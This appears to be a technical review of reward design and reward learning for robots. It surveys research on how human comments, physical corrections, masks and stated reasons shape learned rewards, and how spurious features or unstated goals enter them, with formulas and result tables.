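They also watched 30 experts design a reward for an agent in a four-by-four grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's task was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. The experts chose a learning algorithm, its settings and the reward, which consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

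Even so, 53% of the experts wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one. Booth and colleagues trace many of these errors to a single misunderstanding. The experts scored each situation by how good it seemed compared with the others, but a learning algorithm adds up the scores over time.

Suppose a designer gives −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for hungry but not thirsty, 0.8 for fed but thirsty, and 1 for fed and not thirsty. The order is sensible. But if the food and water are in opposite corners, six steps apart, an agent that both eats and drinks spends much of its time walking back to the water hungry and thirsty, and averages less than 0.2 points per step. An agent that stands at the water and drinks constantly averages more than 0.3. The designer wanted a fed agent but unintentionally gave more reward to one that never eats. The flooding case and the "slow down" penalty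 that made standing still the best option have the same cause.

The study also found that 68% of the experts had fitted their reward to the algorithm or settings they were using. In separate experiments, Booth and colleagues compared 5,196 rewards for this kind of world and found that the ranking under one set-up poorly predicted the ranking under another. Trial and error can therefore leave a term in the reward because it suits the learning algorithm, even if it has nothing to do with the goal. An engineer who later reads the reward can't easily tell which terms were kept for this reason.

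Published papers may not help explain how unstated goals get into a reward. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) examines ten papers on training self-driving cars. For eight of them, the authors described their design process when contacted, and all eight rewards had been adjusted by hand until the car behaved acceptably. Only one of the ten papers fully described the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions for ending a run.

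These people knew the goal precisely, without having to translate it from comments, and still often wrote a reward for something else. Replacing the language model with an engineer would therefore not by itself keep unstated goals out, though an engineer has the advantage of being able to ask the commenter what they meant.

### Which routes are common

The evidence is strongest for misjudging how rewards add up. More than half of the experts made errors that changed the best policy, and flooding recurs in model-written rewards. Inherited terms also seem to be common. The ROSETTA paper describes them as a frequent problem, and the 2026 benchmark gives a plausible reason for them to persist across methods, but neither source reports how often they occur with comments.

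Different models, given quite different prompts, have written rewards that include assumptions about speed, posture or energy use. This is enough evidence to expect such assumptions, but not to estimate how often they occur. In all three cases, the model added the term while responding to a task description.

There is much less evidence for the other routes. The harmful guess about the spinning ball and the clash over releasing the ball each come from a single series of comments. The LMPC sample is only a prompt, with no evidence of how it affects a model. These routes could still be common, since few researchers publish their prompts and intermediate steps in enough detail to trace an added goal.

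The ROSETTA experiments may be able to provide better figures. After each new video, participants said whether the robot had changed in ways they hadn't asked for and, if so, how they felt about it. The published satisfaction figures are based on other questions. Tallying the answers about unrequested changes across the 116 comments would give a first estimate of how often people notice such changes and how often they are glad of them, as with the soup can. The tally would miss any added goal that didn't show in the video, and it would include some accidents of training.

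## Can a comment be treated as evidence about what the person values?

The energy penalty for the running humanoid and the height penalty in GPT-5's walking reward could appear because the model was allowed to write any term. An engineer can restrict the reward to a weighted sum of features chosen in advance, so that a comment can only change the weights.

Yu and colleagues' template also fixes the available terms, but it treats a comment as an instruction, so "Lift it even higher" only changes a number. A learner can instead treat the comment as evidence of the weights the person has in mind, and move its estimate towards weights that would explain what they said. (Inverse Reward Design does the same with a reward that an engineer wrote.) A clear comment moves the estimate further than a vague one, and later comments can outweigh a careless one.

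### What a fixed list prevents, and what it lets through

Suppose a robot arm carries cups, and its feature list contains speed, distance from the laptop, and how upright the cup is. The comment "Way too fast" can lower the weight on speed, but it can't add a reward for staying away from the table's edge, because that isn't on the list. The whole reward is three weights, so a reviewer can see which ones a comment changed.

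However, the robot can learn about only these three things. If someone says "don't carry it over the rug", at best the learner changes nothing. It could also wrongly fit the remark to the features it has. For example, if the person pushes the arm off the rug while speaking, and the push happens to move it farther from the laptop, the learner increases the weight on laptop distance. From then on the robot makes detours around laptops, a goal the person never stated, even though the learner used only approved features.

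Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe this failure for physical corrections in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*. They argue that tracking uncertainty doesn't prevent it, because methods that do so compare the candidate rewards with each other without testing whether any of them is correct.

How much this matters depends on what people ask for. Most of the ROSETTA comments changed the task itself. An engineer listing features for a ball-pushing robot would probably not have thought of spinning the ball on the spot. A fixed list of features suits a robot whose task stays the same and whose users differ mainly in how fast, how close or how carefully they want it done.

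### From sentiment to weights

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* gets from ordinary remarks to weights in three steps:

1. Sentiment-analysis software scores how positive or negative the remark is, on a scale from −30 to 30. Call this score $\zeta$.
2. A classifier works out what the remark is about. It may be what the learner just did ("Keep it up excellent"), something it should have done ("Top left would have been better"), or a feature itself ("The light-blue squares are high valued"). The result is a list $f$ of the features concerned, scaled to add up to 1.
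3. A regression adjusts the weights $w$ so that they account for the sentiment:

$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^\top w,\ \sigma^2)$$

In words, the sentiment should equal the average weight of the features the remark refers to, give or take some noise.

In the researchers' settings, each weight starts at 0 with a variance of 25, and the noise has a variance of 0.5. The remark about light-blue squares, which has a sentiment score of 13, moves the weight on those squares to $\frac{25}{25.5}\times 13 \approx 12.7$ and leaves the other weights unchanged.

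Praise is much less specific. Suppose the learner has just collected equal numbers of pink circles and blue squares, and the person writes "Keep it up excellent", which scores 17. The weights on both rise to about 16.3, even if the person cares only about the circles. The blue squares are then a *spurious feature*, which enters the reward because it coincided with the feedback.

The researchers tested this in an online game. One player, the teacher, could see what each coloured shape was worth. The other, the learner, steered a robot that collected the shapes, and the teacher sent messages after each of ten rounds. Across 104 pairs, teachers mostly praised or criticised what the learner had done. They did this in 63% of rounds, described features in 34%, and named a better move in 6%.

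Another 148 people then each taught one of three artificial learners:

| Learner | Average score, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|
| Sentiment regression alone | 34.7% |
| Sentiment regression plus two assumptions about what people leave unsaid | 42.8% |
| Neural network trained on the earlier games | 35.0% |
| Human, from the earlier games | 44.3% |

The human learners had a small advantage because they could see their score. The artificial learners had a bigger one because the game was so simple that a list of synonyms such as "pink" and "magenta" was enough to match words to features.

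Sentiment is also a rough guide to what a robot should change. "Can it start further back?" requests a change without praise or criticism. The version that scored 42.8% treats a neutral remark as approval of whatever it mentions, which works for "pink circles" but would be wrong for a complaint worded neutrally.

### One feature per correction

Pushing a robot has the same problem as praising it, since a push changes several things at once. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, studied an arm that carries a cup while a person nudges it. From the force of the nudge, their software estimates the path the person wanted, $\xi_H$, and compares it with the path the robot had planned, $\xi_R$. The simplest update is

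$$w' = w + \alpha\,\big(\Phi(\xi_H) - \Phi(\xi_R)\big)$$

where $w$ holds the current weights, $\Phi$ measures how much of each feature a path contains, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Any feature that the nudge increased gains weight, and any feature it reduced loses weight. If the person pushes the arm down towards the table and accidentally tilts the cup, the robot learns to keep the cup low and also learns that tilting is fine.

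A remedy first published in 2018 assumes that each correction concerns a single feature. The robot updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, measured on a scale common to all features. The person can still correct a different feature a moment later.

When the simulated person pushed perfectly, the two rules gave identical results. When the person also tended to pull the arm towards their own body, they had to correct the robot on an average of 5.24 time steps under the full update and 3.56 under the one-feature rule. Much of the difference came from corrections that undid what the robot had learned by accident.

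The results were more mixed when 12 people taught a real robot arm. The one-feature rule produced fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo things. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, the final reward was also more accurate. But when only the height was wrong, the robot learned the height less accurately than with the full update, probably because some pushes changed the angle most and the rule ignored their effect on height. The time and force people used didn't differ significantly, so the rule reduces unintended learning but doesn't clearly make teaching easier.

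It also infers intent only from the size of a change, which can mislead. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, point out that dragging a robot's arm away from a laptop also moves it away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. In one of their tests, a cup stood next to the laptop, and none of the models they tried could infer from the arm's movements that the laptop was the thing to avoid. Their solution is to let the person move the objects instead, though another is to let the person say "laptop".

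### Letting words pick the feature

Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, combine a push with a remark made at the same time. For each feature $i$, the language model GPT-4o supplies three numbers:

- $r_i$ is 1 if the remark concerns the feature and 0 if it doesn't.
- $\mu_i$ is how far, and in which direction, the weight should move.
- $m_i$ is the model's confidence in that shift, from 0 to 1.

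The push supplies a fourth number, $\Delta\Phi_i$, which is how much it changed the feature. The new weight is

$$w_i' = w_i + \frac{\sigma_i^2\,\Delta\Phi_i + \mu_i}{\Lambda_i\,\sigma_i^2 + 1}$$

with

$$\Lambda_i = \frac{1}{\alpha\,(r_i + \epsilon)} \qquad\qquad \sigma_i^2 = k^2\,\frac{(1-m_i)^2}{(m_i + \epsilon')^2}$$

$\Lambda_i$ sets how strongly the learner keeps the old weight. Because $\epsilon$ is tiny, $\Lambda_i$ is very large for a feature the comment doesn't concern. $\sigma_i^2$ measures uncertainty about the suggested shift. It grows as the model's confidence falls, which gives the shift more influence.

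Suppose someone pushes the arm away from a laptop and says "Keep away from the laptop". The push increases the laptop-distance feature by 0.4 and, by accident, reduces the cup's uprightness by 0.3. Both weights start at 1. Take $\alpha = k = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, and ignore $\epsilon'$. GPT-4o marks only the laptop feature as relevant and suggests raising its weight by 1. It suggests no change for uprightness. With a confidence of 0.5 for both features, $\sigma^2 = 1$, so

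$$w_{\text{laptop}}' = 1 + \frac{1 \times 0.4 + 1}{1 \times 1 + 1} = 1.7 \qquad\qquad w_{\text{upright}}' = 1 + \frac{1 \times (-0.3) + 0}{1000 \times 1 + 1} \approx 0.9997$$

The three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Weight on laptop distance | Weight on uprightness |
|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 1 | 1 |
| Full update from the push | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| One feature per push | 1.4 | 1 |
| QuickLAP | 1.7 | 0.9997 |

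Here the one-feature rule also leaves the weight on the cup's uprightness unchanged, because the laptop feature changed most. If the push had reduced uprightness by 0.5, that rule would have lowered the weight on uprightness and left the laptop weight unchanged. QuickLAP's result would have barely changed.

This protection fails if GPT-4o reports a confidence of exactly 1, because $\sigma_i^2$ is then 0 and the formula becomes $w_i + \mu_i$, whatever the value of $r_i$. The prompt asks for a shift and a confidence for every feature, including irrelevant ones, so one overconfident guess could add a full-strength preference that the person never mentioned. This should be rare, since in the researchers' settings even a confidence of 0.99 lets through less than 1% of such a shift. Setting $\mu_i$ to zero wherever $r_i$ is zero would prevent it.

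Another safeguard limits each suggested shift to five times the change the push made to that feature. This stops GPT-4o from turning a small nudge into a huge preference. It also prevents any shift for a feature the push didn't change, however plainly the person talks about it. Someone who comments on a video hasn't pushed anything, so QuickLAP in this form would learn nothing from them. Abi Nader and colleagues leave the case of comments without pushes to future work.

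### How well QuickLAP works

The paper's headline result is a reduction in error of over 70%, where error is the gap between the learned weights and the true ones. In a breakdown by scene, the comparison with learning from pushes alone reaches that level in two cases out of five:

| Simulated scene | Error, pushes alone | Error, QuickLAP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm avoiding a block | 0.102 | 0.044 | 56% |
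| Road with one traffic cone | 0.692 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Road with a cone and a puddle | 0.594 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes with a cone, a puddle and a car | 0.450 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes with several of each | 0.319 | 0.206 | 35% |

The benefit is smallest on the busier roads, where a push is most likely to change several features and language should help most.

Each figure averages over six phrasings, and clearer phrasings worked better. Across the driving scenes, the error was 0.167 for "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.277 for "Be careful", compared with about 0.51 for pushes alone. But all six phrasings meant "avoid the cones", and distance from cones was already on the list of features. The simulations therefore didn't test comments about a feature missing from the list, or comments asking the car to give something less weight.

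On the robot arm, it barely helped to use GPT-4o only to select which features a push could update (the error was 0.100). Almost all the improvement came from the suggested shifts. A version that ignored the push in its update did as well as the full method, though GPT-4o still had information about what the push had changed.

The push mattered more when real users gave the corrections. Fifteen non-experts watched the driving behaviour they were to teach, then corrected a simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice. The full method learned the behaviour more accurately than learning from pushes or language alone, and participants ranked it highest. They found it more understandable and collaborative than learning from pushes alone, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

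The researchers attribute the difference to how people talk. Although the researchers had told participants what to teach, participants almost immediately said things that the list of six features didn't cover, such as "move to the right lane". The list has a feature for staying centred in a lane but none for which lane to be in. QuickLAP still worked because it could rely on the push instead. When one participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle, the words limited the damage from the push.

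### Learning the list from examples

Someone has to write the list of features, and the robot then has to connect words to it. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, replace the written list with a learned one. They train two neural networks on pairs of runs, A and B, each with a sentence describing how B differs from A. One network turns a run into a list of numbers $\phi$, and the other turns a sentence into a list $\psi$ of the same length. Training minimises

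$$L = -\log \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\psi^\top(\phi_B - \phi_A)\big)$$

which makes the sentence point in the direction from A to B. "Move farther from the stove" becomes an arrow, and adding it to any run gives the position of an imaginary run that stays farther from the stove.

The sentences in this training data describe differences and express no preference. Preferences come in afterwards, when a user watches a run and says "move farther from the stove". The learner concludes that the user prefers the imaginary run at $\phi + \psi$ to the real one at $\phi$. It then trains a reward $r$ using the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for the probability that someone prefers one option to another:

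$$P(\text{imaginary run preferred}) = \frac{e^{r(\phi+\psi)}}{e^{r(\phi+\psi)} + e^{r(\phi)}}$$

Ten people used the method to teach a real arm to take a spoon from a hook while avoiding a pan. Compared with choosing between pairs of videos, their ratings averaged 23.9% higher and each answer took 11.3% less time, including the typing. (Eight of the ten were satisfied with the convenience of choosing between videos, and six with that of writing comments.)

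The learned list of features is still short. For the spoon task, Yang and colleagues built the training sentences around three features: speed, distance from the pan, and success with the spoon. They acknowledge that the method is limited to objects in its training data. The learned list is also harder to inspect than a written one, where anyone can see that "rug" is missing. A comment about the rug still produces an arrow, but nobody can easily tell what it points at. Even for familiar features, the arrow pointed the wrong way in 15% to 17% of test cases in the two simulated environments. The reward is also a neural network, so it has no per-feature weights to read.

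### Labelling situations instead of features

Urcelay and co-authors avoid features altogether in their main experiment. A language model receives the comment, the run and the positions of landmarks such as a clock or a couch. It returns a set of situations, each labelled good or bad. In a grid where an agent must follow a path that only the person can see, the estimated value of a square is

$$\hat r = \frac{0.5 + n_{\text{good}}}{1 + n_{\text{good}} + n_{\text{bad}}}$$

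where $n_{\text{good}}$ and $n_{\text{bad}}$ count the labels it has received. A square starts at 0.5, rises to 0.75 after one good label and stays at 0.5 if nobody mentions it. This is in effect a weighted sum with one feature per square. "Go above the clock" therefore affects one place and can't become a general fondness for clocks. The cost is that a remark that really is general, such as "keep away from lamps", has to become a separate label for every square near a lamp.

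For a simulated arm, where no two situations are quite the same, a neural network learns from the labels instead. If a comment specifies only part of a situation, such as where the fingertip should be, the software fills in the rest with random values from earlier runs. This is a better choice than a single best guess, which would reward the same unrequested posture every time.

In tests with 26 participants, the results depended heavily on what people said. Without guidance, some wrote comments like "follow the gray path until you reach the star", but the agent had no information about the path or the star. Others compared the run with an earlier attempt that wasn't available to the model. After four comments, none of the agents followed the path exactly. When participants were told to avoid such remarks and describe places or steps, 25.5% of the agents followed it exactly, about as many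 as when the agent received the true value of every square it visited.

Even with the instructions, only 70.6% of the labels were correct. Replacing GPT-4o with newer models reduced the agent's error by 23% to 30%, and current models would presumably reduce it further. But a better model can't identify a path that isn't in its prompt, and the instructions work by limiting some of the freedom that makes comments attractive.

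### What to conclude from silence

A comment mentions one or two things and leaves out everything else, and these methods handle the omission differently. QuickLAP and Urcelay's grid learner treat it as uninformative. After each remark, the better-scoring sentiment learner makes a further update as if the person had strongly criticised every feature they didn't mention.

Treating unmentioned features as bad made sense in the game, where the teacher's only job was to point out the valuable shapes, but it would be harmful for the arm with the cup. Someone who says "too fast" probably doesn't mention the cup's angle because it is fine, and a robot that took the omission as criticism would start to learn that upright cups are bad. The higher score isn't strong evidence for the assumption, because the same learner also treated neutral remarks as positive, and the researchers didn't test the two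 changes separately.

Yang and colleagues draw the milder conclusion that a user who says "move farther from the stove" probably values that change more than any other they could have asked for. They add a second Bradley–Terry term in which the imaginary run is preferred to the runs that other comments would have produced. This term doesn't lower the estimated value of an upright cup, because asking for an already upright cup to be more upright would gain little.

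The extra term assumes that people mention their biggest complaint first, though they may mention the most recent one or the one that is easiest to describe. In simulation, using both terms worked better than using either alone. But the simulated users chose their comments based on how much each feature could improve the run, which is the assumption behind the extra term. Until someone tests the term on real users, separately from the rest of the method, leaving unmentioned weights unchanged is the safer choice for a robot that already does most of its job well.

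## How can a comment tell the robot what to ignore?

Leaving unmentioned weights unchanged helps only if the robot already has sensible weights. A robot that learns its reward from scratch has to set every weight, including those for features nobody mentioned, so it is especially prone to relying on spurious features.

### The red box

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box big enough to store toys. In every comparison, the person sees the arm pick up a large red box in one rollout and a small blue box in the other, and prefers the large red one.

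Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of size (1 for large, 0 for small) and redness (1 for red, 0 for blue). Under the Bradley–Terry model, these three rewards fit the person's choices equally well:

| Weight on size | Weight on redness | Predicted chance of preferring large red to small blue | Predicted chance of preferring large blue to small red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
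| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

More pairs of the same kind can't distinguish these rewards. If the learner ends up with the last reward, redness is a spurious feature, and the arm will fetch a small red box when it should fetch a large blue one. The person would resolve the ambiguity by adding "because it's the large one."

Testing the reward on new comparisons doesn't reveal the problem if those comparisons contain the same coincidence. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained rewards for three simulated tasks on about 52,000 comparisons each. The rewards predicted 93% to 98% of new comparisons correctly, but robots trained on them did badly. In a scratching task, they succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 97% for robots trained on the true reward.

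In a feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the patient's mouth from the front, so it got closer to the mouth as its distance in front of the mouth shrank. The learned reward used the distance in front, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth. The robot therefore moved the spoon towards the patient's head and even behind it. The reward scored this behaviour above proper feeding, so training the robot better on that reward would not have helped.

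### Marking what matters

One remedy is to use the person's words to decide which measurements the robot may ignore. *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions* (Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) did this for robots that imitate demonstrations. GPT-4 picked out the objects relevant to an instruction, and software blanked out the rest of the image.

*Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to learning rewards from demonstrations, which is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). A robot arm carries a mug of coffee across a table, near a laptop and a person. Nineteen numbers describe each state: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, and seven for the locations of the person, the laptop and the table.

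Each demonstration comes with an instruction $\ell$, such as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o marks each of the 19 numbers as relevant ($m_j = 1$) or irrelevant ($m_j = 0$). This list is the *mask*, which plays much the same role as the relevance marks in QuickLAP. Training then adds a penalty, the masking loss:

$$L_{\text{mask}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{s}\sum_{j=1}^{19} (1 - m_j)\,\big|\,r(s^{(j)} \mid \ell) - r(s \mid \ell)\,\big|\right]$$

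Here $s^{(j)}$ is the state $s$ with a random amount between 0 and 1 added to its $j$-th number. The factor $(1 - m_j)$ removes the relevant numbers from the sum, so the loss measures how much the reward changes when only irrelevant numbers change. The full objective is

$$L_{\text{IRL}} + \lambda L_{\text{mask}}$$

where $L_{\text{IRL}}$ is small when the reward makes the demonstrations likely, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

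In the box example, masking redness would give each reward an average penalty of half its weight on redness, or 0, 0.5 and 1 for the three rewards. The rewards still fit the choices equally well, but the learner now has a reason to pick the one that depends only on size.

A simpler method is to set the numbers GPT-4o masks as irrelevant to zero. But if GPT-4o masks a number that matters, the learner cannot use it. With the penalty, the learner can still use a masked number if the demonstrations support doing so strongly enough.

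The tests used simulated people with preferences about up to five things: the mug's tilt, and its distance from the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face. The score was how often the learned reward ranked the better of two trajectories higher. Masked IRL scored up to 15% better than a model that received the instruction as an extra input, and that model needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match it. Setting numbers to zero worked well when the masks were perfect and poorly when they came from GPT-4o.

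For a test on a real robot arm, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers used each learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories and calculated how far the choice fell short of the best one. The shortfall was 44.8% smaller with GPT-4o's masks than with no masks, and 59.4% smaller with perfect masks. The difference between these figures roughly measures how much GPT-4o's mistakes added to the shortfall.

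### When the instruction is vague

An instruction can leave out the object, as in "Stay away", or what to do about it, as in "Table". Masked IRL clarifies such instructions by giving GPT-5 the instruction, the demonstration, and the shortest path between the same two points. GPT-5 then looks for a clearer instruction that would explain why the two paths differ. If the person steered the arm around the laptop, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop". If the demonstration avoids two objects, GPT-5 can return an instruction for each.

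GPT-5's answers included the right instruction 76.4% of the time. Together with the masks, this step raised the share of correct choices on new preferences by 21.4% over the unmasked model trained on the vague instructions. The test was fairly easy, since the simulated person cared about only one of three objects at a time. The method also needs a demonstration to compare with the shortest path, and someone who comments on a video hasn't given one.

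### Giving a reason for a choice

ReCouPLe, the method that Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues propose for the red-box problem, needs no new demonstration from the person. The person chooses between two rollouts and adds a reason, such as "because it avoids collisions". The reward for a rollout $\tau$ is

$$r(\tau) = \phi(\tau)^\top \theta$$

where $\theta$ is a list of numbers that a language model produces from the task description, and $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of the same length that a neural network produces from the rollout. Only this network learns. The language model also turns the reason into a list, $\psi$, which acts as a direction. ReCouPLe splits the rollout's numbers into a part along that direction and a remainder:

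$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi^\top \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi \qquad\qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

The reward splits in the same way:

$$r = \underbrace{\phi_{\parallel}^\top\theta}_{r_{\parallel}\text{: explained by the reason}} + \underbrace{\phi_{\perp}^\top\theta}_{r_{\perp}\text{: everything else}}$$

Training fits the person's choices using only $r_{\parallel}$, the part of the reward explained by the reason. The strict version of ReCouPLe also penalizes any difference between the two rollouts in the rest of the reward, $r_{\perp}$, by adding the term $(r_{\perp}(\tau_A) - r_{\perp}(\tau_B))^2$. A looser version lets $r_{\perp}$ differ, as long as $r_{\parallel}$ differs more.

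The main test recreates the red-box problem in ManiSkill, with an arm that should handle the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red when the task was to pick it up and always blue when the task was to place it in a bin. The reason was always that the cube is larger. The researchers then swapped the colours and checked how often each reward preferred the right rollout:

| Training method | Pick up, colours swapped | Place in bin, colours swapped |
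|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 60% | 82% |
| Choices, with the reason as an extra training signal | 62% | 80% |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82% | 94% |
| ReCouPLe, looser | 63% | 81% |

With the original colours, all four methods scored at least 94%. Supplying the reason barely helped here on its own, so the benefit comes from forcing the reason to explain the choice. Increasing the comparisons per task from 200 to 2,000 raised learning from choices alone from 57% to 69% on picking up, still below the 73% that strict ReCouPLe scored with 200. With 2,000, strict ReCouPLe scored 91%.

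The advantage was larger when the learner learned from camera images. With four tasks, both versions of ReCouPLe scored at least 96% after the colour swap, compared with 53% to 87% for learning from choices alone. But when the learner received the cubes' measurements instead of images, the strict version did slightly worse than choices alone on one of the four tasks.

ReCouPLe still worked when some reasons were missing or worded differently. It scored 78% on picking up when only a quarter of the choices came with a reason, and 87% when the researchers used 16 phrasings of the reason. However, software generated all the choices and reasons, and every reason was true. The researchers acknowledge that reasons from real people may be unreliable.

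### Editing the list of features

Comments arrive one at a time, and a later comment can make an earlier one obsolete. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which keeps a readable list of features and uses GPT-4o to edit it after each comment. GPT-4o can add a missing feature, broaden one that is too narrow, or mask one that no longer matters. The weights then come from demonstrations. (FLEX therefore gets nothing about weights from a comment such as "stay even further away from the laptop".)

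One of the test sequences involves an arm carrying coffee, and a person who wants to protect electronics:

1. The table holds only a bowl. The person wrongly thinks it matters and says "Go near the bowl", so FLEX adds a bowl feature.
2. A laptop appears. "Don't spill on my laptop" adds a laptop feature.
3. The bowl is now next to the laptop, and the two features pull the arm in opposite directions. "Wait, ignore the bowl now" masks the bowl.
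4. A phone lies by the laptop. The arm avoids both, so the person is satisfied, although the phone isn't on the list.
5. The laptop is gone, and the arm passes over the phone. After "Don't spill on my phone too", FLEX broadens the laptop feature to cover all electronics.

A translator that can only add features fails at the third step, for the same reason that adding reward terms can't cancel an old requirement. In the fourth step, the arm behaved correctly only because the phone happened to be near the laptop, so watching the robot isn't enough.

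The researchers first compared FLEX with three alternatives in a small grid world, on a scale from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best:

| Method | Needs an addition | Needs broadening | Needs a mask | Needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Only adds features | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Lists everything, then only masks | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
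| Rewrites the whole list in one go | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

In simulated arm tasks with sequences like the one above, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two comments and kept it. The alternatives got worse as comments accumulated, partly because they collected spurious features. With each spurious feature, the learner has another coincidence it could mistake for a preference. In one of the tasks Tien, He and colleagues tested, the robot also did worse the more irrelevant features they left in.

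Twelve people then corrected a simulated arm with FLEX and two of the alternatives, typing five comments for each method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the method that only adds features on task performance, understanding what they wanted, and avoiding unintended changes. They also rated it significantly higher than the method that only masks on understanding, but its advantage on avoiding unintended changes was borderline significant. The questions about unintended changes are especially relevant here because they asked whether the robot had wrongly revised things the person didn't want to change.

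In a later offline test, the researchers combined the participants' comments with demonstrations on a real robot arm. FLEX again learned the intended reward, and the alternatives again got worse.

However, the participants were teaching preferences the researchers had chosen. The researchers told the software in advance what counted as right, such as avoiding all electronics, and showed participants the ideal path, so broadening "laptop" to "electronics" was correct by design. Outside the experiment, the same broadening could add an unstated goal. Someone who says "stay away from my laptop" may be on a video call and not mind the robot passing near a calculator. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), a related method that broadens rewards according to inferred intent, has this weakness too. Its researchers note that the language model may vary unpredictably in how broadly it describes the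 intent, and that the method still broadens the reward when the intent is uncertain.

### Silence is weak evidence

"Ignore the bowl now" tells the robot directly to drop a feature. In most of these experiments, however, the person mentions only what matters, and the learner infers that the rest doesn't. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) makes this assumption explicit. If someone prefers one mushroom to another because of its colour and shape, the method infers that weight is irrelevant. It then swaps the two mushrooms' weights and adds the result to the training data as if the person had made the same choice again.

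That is often reasonable for mushrooms, but it is risky for a robot carrying coffee. In *Masked IRL*, the accurate mask for "Stay away from the laptop" keeps the positions of the gripper and the laptop and hides everything else, including all nine numbers for the gripper's orientation. The masking loss then pushes the learner towards a reward that is the same whether the mug is tilted or upright. Few people would think to say that they want the coffee to stay in the mug, but here they have to.

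*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) notes that speakers leave out whatever they think the context supplies. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) add that people easily forget preferences that their surroundings already satisfy. Their example is a person who asks a robot to go to a purple door and doesn't mention the vase in the way. The intact vase is evidence that people there have avoided breaking it, and their method learns from that. The method fails for a vase that was never near the person's own route, because its condition then reveals little.

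Leaving something out of a reward can do more harm the harder the robot pursues that reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which optimising a reward that omits some of what a person values eventually makes the outcome arbitrarily bad for them. It also shows that letting the person update the reward over time can help, which is one reason to collect comments repeatedly.

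The methods differ in how much they infer from what a comment leaves out. Strict ReCouPLe requires only that the unmentioned features not favour either of the two rollouts the person compared. If the mug was upright in both, the comparison implies nothing directly about tilted mugs. Masked IRL makes a much stronger inference from the same comment. It adds noise to every masked number, which trains the reward to ignore those numbers even in situations that no demonstration contained.

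Even the weaker inference can be wrong. In some of the ReCouPLe tests, several things contributed to each choice and the simulated person named just one. When the background colour was misleading, the looser version did better than the strict one, scoring 79% against 71% on one task and 90% against 76% on another. The researchers suggest that with such data the strict version may penalise differences that really matter. (On a new task without the misleading background, the strict version was slightly ahead.)

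### How often the masks are wrong

The best figures come from *Masked IRL*, which compares GPT-4o's masks with the simulated person's true preferences:

| Instruction | Share of marked numbers that really mattered | Share of numbers that mattered that GPT-4o marked |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Vague | 53% | 91% |
| Vague, then clarified by GPT-5 | 71% | 88% |

With clear instructions, GPT-4o kept some irrelevant numbers but never dropped a relevant one. These mistakes could let in spurious features, but they don't hide anything the person asked for. With vague instructions, it dropped 9% of the relevant numbers. Clarification made the masks tighter but didn't reduce this figure, which was 12% afterwards, though the difference could be chance. We would expect this if GPT-5 sometimes picked the wrong object, since a precise instruction about the table gives GPT-4o good reason to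 hide the laptop, even if the person meant the laptop.

FLEX's masking step made the wrong edit in 4 of 105 trials in the grid world. Its prompt calls for the "minimal set" of features, which encourages the model to drop features. In a sample input, the list contains the bowl, the coffee's orientation and the laptop, and the person says, "Ignore what I said about the bowl, just avoid the laptop". A model that took "just" literally would also mask the coffee's orientation, although an earlier comment had asked the robot not to swing the coffee so much. The prompt includes the earlier comments, so the model has the information to avoid this mistake.

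These error rates count only preferences that the researchers had written down as correct, so they don't measure how often a mask drops something that a real person took for granted. An earlier paper, *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024), describes a user who says "throw away the can" and also wants the robot to avoid electronics on the way. A mask based on the words alone hides a drill on the floor. The paper's method detects that the user's demonstrations go around a drill but not around a shirt, and has GPT-4 suggest a preference that would explain the difference. A real robot that had seen only the drill then avoided a laptop as well. In simulation, the method did significantly better than masks based on words alone in four of nine scenarios.

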